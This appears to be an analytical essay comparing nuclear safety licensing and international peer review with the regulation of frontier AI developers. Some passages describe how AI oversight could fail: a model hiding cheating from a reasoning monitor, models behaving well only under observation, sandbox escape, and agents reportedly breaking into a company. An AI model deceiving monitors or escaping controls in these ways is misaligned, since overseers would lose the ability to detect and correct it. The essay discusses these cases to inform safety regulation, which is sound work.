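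0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a flood. The shared cause alone then has a probability of

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

or once in 1,000 demands. Coincidences among the remaining independent failures add less than one in a million. The common-cause failures have made the system about a thousand times less reliable, although each barrier, tested by itself, is exactly as good as before.

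If a fault that requires these barriers occurs once every ten years, core damage occurs once in 10 million years when the barriers fail independently. With the shared cause, it occurs once in 10,000 years, which equals the target frequency for an existing plant and is ten times the target for a new one. Adding a fourth barrier that the same flood could disable would hardly help, but moving one barrier to higher ground might help a great deal. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami then disabled most of the backup generators or the equipment that connected them.

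### Developers' safety frameworks and safety cases

Several AI developers have written their own safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to a system's capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards in place during its development. The thresholds apply to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Several capabilities that matter more directly for loss of control, such as autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, were only "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations.

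Unlike a framework, which sets general rules, a safety case has to justify a decision about a particular system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development and describes uses for it in both self-regulation and government regulation.

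OpenAI moved towards this practice after agents it was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. Early evidence that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities contributed to the decision.

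OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

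*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several checks in OpenAI's guidelines. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

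The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) fills part of this gap with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

These procedures resemble Articles 14 and 19 fairly closely. A developer must analyse the dangers before it goes ahead, set limits and stop when the system crosses them. The automatic pause works much like the system that shuts down a reactor when an instrument reading goes out of range. The main difference is that the decisions fall to a head of research and a chief scientist, whose job is to build the models, whereas Article 8 exists to keep the people who promote nuclear power separate from those who license it.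 A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions, but it too belongs to the organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside assessors examine parts of its work.

OpenAI also uses the language of defence in depth. Its November post describes four layers of protection: isolated computing environments (sandboxes), monitoring, training models to be aligned, and controls in the surrounding system. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring.

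These layers may share causes of failure. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works best if the model writes down what it is about to do. One training mistake could produce a model that cheats and also leaves the cheating out of its reasoning, which would weaken two layers. Under one of OpenAI's guidelines, the automated graders that assign rewards should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalized for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing such plans down.

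Capability is a second possible shared cause of failure, because a model that is good at finding flaws in a sandbox may also be good at finding flaws in the monitor. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having its strongest models try to escape. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but they don't measure what share of failures would affect several layers together. Without a credible estimate of that share, nobody can repeat the three-barrier calculation for an AI system. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would give a reassuringly low figure with little evidence to support it.

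### Which regulators can refuse permission

US senators discussed licences for AI at the May 2023 hearing where Altman testified. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) quotes Senator Peter Welch as saying "you don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license". Welch wanted AI systems to require licences and independent tests too. The laws that followed in Europe, California and New York took a different approach.

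The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, lists loss of control among these risks. Developers do not need a licence, but the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

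California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and causing mass casualties or very large losses. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow the developer's own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, rather like a licence condition that the operator drafted. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and creates a state office to oversee developers.

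| Rules | Who judges whether the system is safe enough beforehand | Can a public authority refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing under the Convention | National regulator | Yes, and it can suspend or revoke a licence |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Senior staff of OpenAI | No; only OpenAI's own reviewers have a veto |
| EU AI Act | The developer | No, but the Commission can later require it to withdraw or recall a model |
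| California's law | The developer | No; penalties follow a violation |
| New York's law | The developer | No; penalties follow a violation |

The Commission's power comes closest to that of a nuclear regulator, and a recall is the closest AI equivalent of Article 6. A recall could work well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it would do little about a model that people have already downloaded, because each copy would keep working. It is also poorly suited to dangers that arise during training, before there is any product to withdraw.

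OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It covers the models OpenAI has released and some internal models that might circumvent oversight. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI wrote that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can therefore change those practices more easily than a nuclear plant operator can change the terms of its licence.

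Competition gives an AI company a reason not to pause training for safety. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI complained of losing ground to competitors when it paused training, and of not knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI still paused, so self-regulation has some effect. But a reactor operator that shuts down for repairs knows that its competitors also need a licence, and OpenAI had no similar assurance.

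### Two proposals, and the missing numbers

Two papers from 2024 apply nuclear safety regulation to AI. *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) argues for international AI safety rules that draw on the IAEA's regulatory practice. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would place the burden of proof on developers of high-risk AI, who would have to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below fixed thresholds and could not rely on a lack of evidence that a system is dangerous.

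Much of the IAEA model does not depend on numerical standards. Countries could agree that AI developers bear the prime responsibility for safety, that the regulator must be independent, and that developers must analyse dangers in advance and report incidents. A committee could write these principles down now, and governments could adopt them at their own pace.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards that define good evidence and set a minimum level of rigour for safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If the companies control this body, it will differ from the IAEA, where governments nominate the experts on the committees and sit on the Board that approves the requirements.

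Standards without numbers are also hard to apply without experience. A nuclear regulator can interpret a phrase such as "reasonably practicable improvements" because decades of experience with similar plants have shown what is practicable. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a new regulator would have little to compare them with.

Wasil and colleagues offer more specific tests. They group technical evidence by whether it concerns how a model behaves, what goes on inside it, or how developers built it. In one test, developers would receive a set of models with identical outputs, some of which follow instructions only when they appear to be under observation. The developers would have to identify those models using only the models' internal workings. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that research on internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully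 strengthen a case for safety. They would also accept evidence about the developer's organisation, such as its information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

For widespread loss of control, which they say could lead to human extinction, they give an example threshold of 1 in 100,000. They stress that their thresholds are only illustrations. The figure looks similar to the target for core damage at a new reactor, but the nuclear target is a frequency per year of operation, while theirs has no period or unit. If it applied to each training run, and the industry carried out 1,000 runs a year, the annual risk would be about 1 in 100. A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole industry would be a thousand times stricter.

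The comparison also doesn't account for how much worse human extinction would be than core damage. Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths from radiation. A 1 in 100,000 chance of all 8 billion people dying amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Wasil and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases one of its safety goals on consequences instead, under which the risk of death from reactor accidents should stay below 0.1% of certain other risks that people already face.

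Even with a clear unit, a developer would struggle to show that it meets such a limit. Testing alone would require about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. AI developers, unlike reactor operators, can run that many trials. But the trials would have to resemble real use, and the result would be useless if the model behaves differently when tested. Each new model would also need new trials.

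Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of a meltdown without testing one. They combine failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, which have failed often enough in ordinary service to give usable figures, with a model of how the parts interact. For a trained AI system, there is no agreed list of such parts or account of how one failure leads to another.

A licensing system for AI could start without agreed failure rates, as nuclear licensing did. US regulators licensed dozens of power reactors before the first full probabilistic study of reactor accidents appeared in 1975. They required plants to survive specified accidents and to meet safety margins and physical design limits. One such limit keeps the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) during a loss of cooling, because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle. An AI licensing system would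 still need limits with a known reason behind them, as this one has.

InfoCom's report of 1 December 2026 describes an OpenAI proposal, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, to cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and to require proof of adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level. The cap would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests. Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number that a developer can track throughout training.

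But it is a poor substitute for a temperature limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI published, because those come from its internal code. No one knows at what value a model becomes able to escape control. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

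Limits on how a developer runs its systems are easier to set. Help Net Security describes an OpenAI rule for its more capable models. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses. A regulator could write a rule like this into a licence and check the logs without knowing how likely any particular model is to try to escape.

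## How states review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

A nuclear operator answers to its national regulator, whose government must in turn answer to other governments under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. About every three years, each party reports on how it meets its duties. The other parties read the report, ask questions and comment, but they cannot inspect a plant or impose a penalty.

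### Why the negotiators chose incentives

Monica Washington's 1997 law review article, *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, describes two camps in the negotiations. Countries with few or no nuclear plants mostly favoured compulsory controls under the IAEA. Regulators, nuclear engineers and governments with large nuclear programmes preferred incentives. The two camps settled on the idea that a state's "enlightened self-interest" in safe plants would do more for safety than outside control.

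The IAEA had little experience of imposing safety requirements. From 1960 its rules allowed it to send safety inspectors to some of the projects it assisted, but it never inspected one without an invitation. In 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" in those rules with "safety missions".

Washington gives several reasons for governments' reluctance. Many saw safety as a domestic matter. Some feared that a common standard would be set at the lowest level everyone could accept and would undermine stricter national rules. Reactor designs also varied, and an operator could sometimes make up for an old design with more careful procedures, so a uniform rule might rule out a plant that was safe enough. Countries short of electricity accepted more risk than others.

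The drafters also softened the wording on shutdowns because some states said they could not afford to close reactors without compensation. China and most developing countries considered help with safety upgrades essential to the treaty, but the main industrialised countries did not want to be obliged to provide it. If the treaty had made inspection compulsory, it is likely that states with little to inspect would have joined but several that ran reactors would not have.

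The Convention was meant to work through peer pressure instead of compulsion. Washington traces peer review to science and medicine, where careless researchers can lose grants and promotions once colleagues have seen their work. The comparison overstates the pressure on states, because a government with a poor review does not usually depend on its reviewers for anything. Eastern European governments in the 1990s were an exception. They needed money to upgrade their plants, and Washington notes that this pushed them to cooperate with international bodies.

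### One review cycle

The most recent review cycle ended with the 10th Review Meeting in April 2026 (Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, *Summary Report*, 2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Organisational meeting; parties divide into seven country groups |
| 1 September 2025 | National reports due |
| 15 December 2025 | Written questions and comments due |
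| 16 March 2026 | Answers due |
| 13–24 April 2026 | Review meeting in Vienna |

The national report covers the country's whole nuclear safety programme. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), a handbook for officials, advises the regulator to write the report with help from the plants' licence holders. A country without nuclear plants can send a short report, mainly on its laws, its regulator and its emergency plans.

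Any party can then send written questions to any other. In 2026 the parties asked 5,481 questions and received answers to all but 79. The French regulator, ASNR, reports in *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that its staff drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries. France received more than 240 questions, which ASNR and the plant operators answered together.

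Each country group mixes large and small nuclear programmes with countries that have none. One group in 2026 included Ukraine and Canada, which run many reactors, as well as Iceland and Zimbabwe. Its chairman came from the French regulator, because officers may not serve in their own country's group. An official called the rapporteur drafts a review report on each country and sends it to the group two weeks before the meeting. In the session, the country presents its own report and responds to the written questions. The group discusses both, then agrees on the final review report by consensus. Each group handled only two or three countries a day in 2026, so most of the detailed work had to be done in writing beforehand.

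The groups sort their findings under four headings:

| Finding | Meaning | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice | A new approach, beyond what the rules require, that others could adopt | 22 |
| Area of good performance | Work done well, even if other countries already do the same | 207 |
| Challenge | A demanding task or a weakness that the country must deal with | 164 |
| Suggestion | An improvement that the country needs to make to carry out its duties | 57 |

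*CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), by the Swiss regulator ENSI, reports that reviewers found four areas of good performance in Switzerland and one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts. France's review group found one good practice and nine areas of good performance. It also identified two key issues for the French regulator: examining several applications for new reactors at the same time, and taking a position on running existing reactors for more than 60 years.

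None of these difficulties concerns a fault at a particular plant. A group has only a few hours for each country, so it can ask whether the regulator has enough staff, money and authority to check that a pump works, but it cannot check the pump itself.

In the second week, all the parties meet again. The rapporteurs present their groups' findings, each country can respond, and the meeting adopts a summary report by consensus. The 2026 report lists five common issues that the President recommended parties cover, where relevant, in their next national reports: the shortage of skilled staff, extreme weather, the use of AI in nuclear safety work, emergency planning for disasters and armed conflict, and unreliable supply chains. The next review meeting is due in April 2029.

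### What the public can read

Article 27 of the Convention makes the debates on national reports confidential. It also protects trade secrets, personal data and national security information that a government identifies as protected when submitting them. According to the IAEA's handbook, the confidentiality is meant to encourage open and frank discussion.

The summary report is public, and journalists may watch the parties adopt it. Since the 7th Review Meeting in 2017, the IAEA has also published each national report within about 90 days of the meeting unless the government objects. Twelve governments had already released theirs on the agency's website by the 2026 meeting.

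The country review reports contain the findings on each country, and the IAEA puts them on a password-protected website for the parties. A government can publicise the findings on itself, as Switzerland and France did. Otherwise, the public can usually read a government's account of its own nuclear safety but not what the other governments thought of it.

The United States warned in 1997 that the parties should not shrink from "naming names". In 2026 the parties named every country that filed its national report late or not at all, but the summary report does not link any safety weakness to a particular country.

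### Parties that do not take part

Articles 5 and 24 require parties to submit reports and attend meetings, but the Convention has no sanction for parties that don't. In 2026, 13 parties filed no national report and another 11 filed late. Eleven parties did not attend the meeting, including nine of the 13 that filed no report. Eight more attended but did not present a report to their group, and 33 parties had asked no written questions.

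As early as 2002, six parties neither submitted a report nor attended the review meeting at the IAEA, according to a chronology that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, kept until April 2026. Lebanon, Mali and Moldova were among the six. None of these three filed a report in 2026 either, although Moldova did attend.

The chronology and the IAEA's records for 1999 and 2026 show no clear trend in attendance.

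| Review meeting | Parties | Attended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 2005 | 55 | 50 | 91% |
| 2008 | 61 | 55 | 90% |
| 2011 | 72 | 61 | 85% |
| 2017 | 80 | 77 | 96% |
| 2026 | 98 | 87 | 89% |

Thirteen countries, including Mali, filed no report, which does little harm because none of them has reactors to report on. Lapses by countries with nuclear programmes matter more. Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear plant, did not answer the written questions it received. China, which is building more reactors than any other country, filed its report late.

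The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety acknowledged in 2026 that incomplete participation limits how well the review works, and that the presidents of the two previous meetings had raised the same issue. They encouraged all parties to take part and asked the IAEA to continue training officials.

### The dispute over Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power plant in Europe, since March 2022. In its national report for the 2026 meeting, Russia claimed that the plant had passed into its jurisdiction.

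At the IAEA meeting, Euratom and 26 of the 27 EU member states condemned the claim in a joint statement, which 11 other countries, including Ukraine, supported. The statement listed ten articles of the Convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from carrying out. For example, Ukraine's regulator can no longer enter the site, so it cannot inspect the plant or make sure the licence holder meets its responsibilities. The statement also accused Russia of constantly shelling the substations and power lines that supply Ukraine's nuclear plants.

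The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) argues more narrowly that under Article 4 only Ukraine may report on the plant, and that a report by a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates the plant could undermine the whole peer review. The UK asked the meeting to reject Russia's report on the plant.

The summary report records that an unnamed party could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia and refers readers to their statements in a separate report by the President. ENSI says this wording took long, hard-fought negotiations and credits Swiss mediation with the final consensus. Any party, including Russia, could have blocked the text under the consensus rule, which probably explains its cautious wording.

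The Convention offers no way to settle such a dispute. Article 29 requires parties that disagree about the Convention's meaning to consult one another at a meeting, and, as Washington points out, it does not provide for referral to a court. The review procedure assumes that the government reporting on a plant has lawful authority over it and wants it to be safe, but the parties could not agree on whose plant Zaporizhzhia was.

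The rest of the review went ahead. While at war, Ukraine submitted a full national report and asked other parties 276 questions. The country groups mostly finished on time.

### Fukushima as a test of peer review

Japan had taken part in the reviews since the first meeting in 1999. In 2007 it also invited a team of foreign regulators, organised by the IAEA, to examine its own nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. The team judged that the regulator was effectively independent of the energy agency in the same ministry and suggested that Japanese law could make this clearer. It also recommended clarifying how the regulator's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body.

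The meltdowns at Fukushima began on 11 March 2011. The 5th Review Meeting opened in Vienna less than four weeks later, and the parties spent much of it discussing the accident. They still found a high degree of compliance with the Convention, as they had in 2008.

That verdict may have been accurate. The Convention asks mainly for laws, institutions and procedures, and a country can have all of these and still have a sea wall that is too low. In 2008 the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach more than 15 metres, while the plant was prepared for about 6. TEPCO did not give the regulator this result until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami and long after Japan's national report for that year's meeting was due. Because the regulator did not have the figure earlier, foreign reviewers could not ask about it.

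The reviewing states knew that Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Japanese government's organisation chart showed how weak the separation required by Article 8 was. In 2012, a commission of the Japanese parliament concluded that the Fukushima accident was man-made and that the regulator had served the interests of the industry it was supposed to oversee. Japan took nuclear regulation away from the ministry in September 2012, eighteen months after the meltdowns.

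The Fukushima accident is strong evidence that peer review can miss a serious and visible weakness. It is weaker evidence about the review's overall value, because nobody can count the accidents that reviewers' questions helped to prevent. Even a reviewer who had recognised the problem in Japan could only have recommended a change.

### The Swiss proposal and the Vienna Declaration

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to Article 18, the Convention's article on design and construction. New plants would have to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. The same objectives would be used to identify and carry out suitable improvements at existing plants. This was the most expensive part of the proposal, because an operating reactor is much harder to modify than a design.

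In 2014 the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. American officials argued, among other things, that ratification could take many years and leave parties under different rules in the meantime. This concern had some basis, since an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties ratify it, and then binds only those that have ratified it.

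The conference could not agree on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. For new plants, the Declaration has much the same objectives as the Swiss text. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for timely improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The Convention already contained similar duties to improve plants that existed when a state joined (Article 6) and to assess safety throughout a plant's life (Article 14). The Declaration, which is not legally binding, adds a goal for the improvements.

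The Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety agreed to report on the Declaration's principles from 2017 onwards, so reviewers can ask a government what it has done about its older plants. In 2026 the parties recorded that national reports, which governments wrote about themselves, "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles.

A smaller group of states can accept stronger commitments, as the EU's members have. A 2009 directive made the Convention's obligations mandatory for nuclear plants in the EU, and in July 2014 the member states wrote an objective close to the Swiss proposal into EU law. EU courts and institutions can enforce that law, while the Convention has no comparable bodies.

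### Does the review make plants safer?

The IAEA believes that peer review improves safety. In its overview of the Convention, it argues that writing a national report makes a government assess itself, that questions and discussion spread good practice, and that taking part helps to win public trust. These benefits are plausible, but they all describe what happens during the review, not measured improvements in safety.

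Most parties that replied to a survey for GAO's *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 report by the US Congress's audit office, also considered the Convention useful. They particularly valued the duties to have a strong, independent regulator and to write a national report every three years. They replied the year before Fukushima, and officials who have spent months on a review have some reason to think it worthwhile.

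In 2002 the parties judged that they had made significant progress since the first review in areas such as legislation, the independence of regulators and upgrades to older plants. They also noted that some countries had not clearly shown what they had changed in response to that review. Several countries with old Soviet-designed reactors were then applying to join the EU, and Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed to close reactors as a condition of joining. EU membership was a much larger reward than anything peer review offers.

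The best argument for the Convention may be its wide membership. It has grown from 50 parties at the first review meeting to 98, and every country with an operating nuclear power plant has joined except Iran. A stricter treaty might have done more for its members but attracted far fewer of them. Questions from other countries, even polite ones, can also strengthen a regulator that wants more staff or has to argue with a powerful electricity company at home.

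Before the first review meeting, Washington foresaw the main criticism, that reviewers might sympathise too much with colleagues who face the same difficulties, or go easy on them in the hope of similar treatment. They might also tone down their public comments to avoid drawing attention to the dangers of nuclear power. She recommended small groups with long-serving members, because peer pressure works best among people who know one another, but warned that too much camaraderie could discredit the process. She also proposed that some reviewers visit countries before each meeting, but such visits have not become part of the Convention's review.

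In 2026, the review groups issued 229 commendations and 221 challenges and suggestions. These totals do not show whether reviewers are too polite, because the countries may have deserved that balance. The parties noticed that groups still applied different standards, despite checklists meant to make them consistent, so a country's result may depend partly on its group.

Researchers could get better evidence by taking the challenges and suggestions from one meeting and checking how many the countries had resolved by the next, and whether they fixed those problems faster than similar ones that no reviewer had raised. They could also check whether earlier country review reports had mentioned the weaknesses that led to serious incidents. The defenders would have a strong case if reviewers regularly identified such weaknesses and governments acted on them, but the critics would have one if the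 reports were full of praise for plants that later had trouble.

The parties have the documents needed to study whether the reviews make reactors safer, but these are mostly unavailable to outsiders. Comparing members with non-members would not help much, because Iran is the only non-member with an operating plant. In 2026 the parties asked the President and Vice-Presidents to survey how well the review process works, with a focus on recent changes. The survey may improve the procedure, but asking participants again will not show whether the reactors are safer.

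### Do states review one another's AI rules?

Three international arrangements for AI somewhat resemble the Convention's review, but none of them has governments regularly report on their regulation of AI developers and answer one another's questions about it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their systems and deal with incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part. Publishing the answers makes the framework more open than the Convention in that respect. But the answers come from developers, who are the counterparts of nuclear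 licence holders, and no government has to respond to questions about how it supervises developers.

Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, launched a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint tests, several institutes examine the same AI model and compare their methods and results. This could reveal that one institute's tests are weaker than another's, but not whether an institute's government would act on a dangerous result. Most of the institutes have no regulatory powers. China, which has several leading AI developers, was not a founding member.

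The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership, because every UN member state can take part. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts, and scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments and other participants exchange experience at these meetings, and the co-chairs write a summary. The resolution that created the Dialogue does not require national reports, written questions or findings on individual countries.

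A fourth arrangement, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, has reporting rules closer to those of the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024 and obliges each party to report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a report could satisfy it without explaining how the government would prevent a developer from losing control of a system.

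| Arrangement | Who reports | What they examine | Do states question one another's regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Governments | National safety systems | Yes, in writing and in person |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies | Developers' own practices | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Institutes, on joint tests | AI models and test methods | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody is obliged to | AI governance in general | Only in open discussion |
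| Council of Europe convention | Governments | Protection of rights and democracy | Possibly, but not specifically on loss of control |

Governments could organise a closer equivalent without inspectors. The OECD runs a tougher peer review under its Anti-Bribery Convention. Officials from two countries examine a third, visiting it to talk to prosecutors and companies, and the OECD publishes a report that the country under review cannot veto. Peer review can therefore work without the secrecy that governments chose for the nuclear reviews.

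Few countries have developers of the most capable AI systems, but the others could still help review those that do. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the 61 parties without nuclear power plants can question the 37 that have them. A country with no large AI developer could similarly ask the United States or China who checks a developer's safety case and who can stop a training run. The United States would have trouble answering the second question today, because the laws in California and New York don't give any authority the power to refuse permission in advance.

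The timetable would need more changes. In the nuclear review, the national reports are more than seven months old when the groups discuss them, and the next ones are due more than two years later. Reactors change slowly enough for this schedule, but an AI developer can replace its leading model within seven months, so a government could be answering questions about systems that people no longer use.

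## On-site reviews by experts and by other operators

Reviewers under the Convention on Nuclear Safety work from documents and don't inspect reactors, but other reviewers visit sites. The IAEA sends foreign experts to review power plants and foreign regulators to review national regulators. The companies that run reactors also review one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) worldwide.

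| | IAEA visit to a plant (OSART) | IAEA visit to a regulator (IRRS) | Review by fellow operators (INPO and WANO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invites | The operator, through its government | The government | Companies accept regular reviews as members |
| Who comes | Two IAEA leaders and experts from other countries | Senior regulators from other countries | Staff of INPO or WANO and of other operators |
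| Length of a full visit | Two and a half weeks | About two weeks | About two weeks |
| What they see | Documents, staff and daily work | Laws, the regulator's work and some sites | Daily work and simulated emergencies |
| What the public can read | The report, unless the state objects within 90 days | The report, if the government agrees | Nothing about individual plants |
| Who follows up | Part of the same team, after 12–18 months | A smaller team, after 2–4 years | INPO or WANO, through monitoring and later visits |

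### IAEA missions to plants

The IAEA set up its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme in 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and sent the first team to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. Demand grew after Chernobyl. Washington counts 13 missions from 1983 to 1986 and ten in 1987 alone. By October 2021, teams had carried out 211 missions at 118 plants in 37 countries (IAEA 2021). That averages fewer than two per plant over 38 years, so most operators rarely host one.

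A review by the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) is slow and courteous. Under the *OSART Guidelines* (2022), the operator applies 18 to 24 months ahead. IAEA staff then visit to teach the plant's employees the review method, and the plant assesses itself against the agency's safety standards. The plant can declare weaknesses in advance. If the team agrees with the diagnosis and considers the plant's response reasonable, the team records the weakness as a "self-identified issue". Reviewers need at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, including five as a supervisor or manager in the area they review, and none may come from the host country.

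During the mission, reviewers read procedures and interview staff, but they give priority to watching people work, which can reveal gaps between the written rules and practice. Every afternoon, each reviewer goes over the day's facts with their counterpart at the plant. When the team finds a shortfall against an IAEA standard, it makes a recommendation or a milder suggestion, which sets out the performance the plant should achieve but lets the plant choose the method. Reviewers cannot order changes, and the guidelines state that a mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor an audit against national rules.

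A plant that knows the review date more than a year ahead can prepare for it, but two weeks of routine maintenance are harder to stage than a guided tour, particularly for visitors who have done the same job. When part of the team returns, it rates each issue as resolved, progressing satisfactorily or progressing insufficiently. If too many are progressing insufficiently, for example more than half of ten or more issues, the IAEA recommends that the country invite another follow-up a year later.

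### IAEA missions to regulators

The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) reviews the regulators who supervise nuclear plants. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* divide the review into ten core modules, which cover the legal framework, the regulator's main tasks (such as authorisation, inspection and enforcement) and emergency planning. The country first assesses itself, and then a team led by a senior regulator from another country visits. The guidelines suggest a ten-year cycle, but each government decides whether to request a review.

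In 2010 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hosted 20 experts for two weeks. They worked mostly at its headquarters but also visited a regional office and two nuclear plants. According to the NRC, they made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions and noted 25 good practices. The NRC put their report on its public website. Five experts came back in 2014 to check on progress.

The British mission of October 2019 lasted 11 days and covered 15 regulatory bodies, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019) reported. Its report could be published only if ministers agreed. When a team returned in January 2024, it found that the UK had dealt with 19 of the 24 recommendations, according to the UK government's *Nuclear and radiological safety*. The other five were still open after more than four years, and the IAEA had no way to speed them up. A mission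 can also reach an unsound verdict, as the 2007 mission to Japan did.

### Reviews by fellow operators in the United States

American utilities founded INPO in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, each plant hosts a visit about every two years, alternating between a full WANO peer review and a smaller INPO visit. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 specialists. The smaller visit has a core team of four, and INPO adds more people if the plant has been performing badly.

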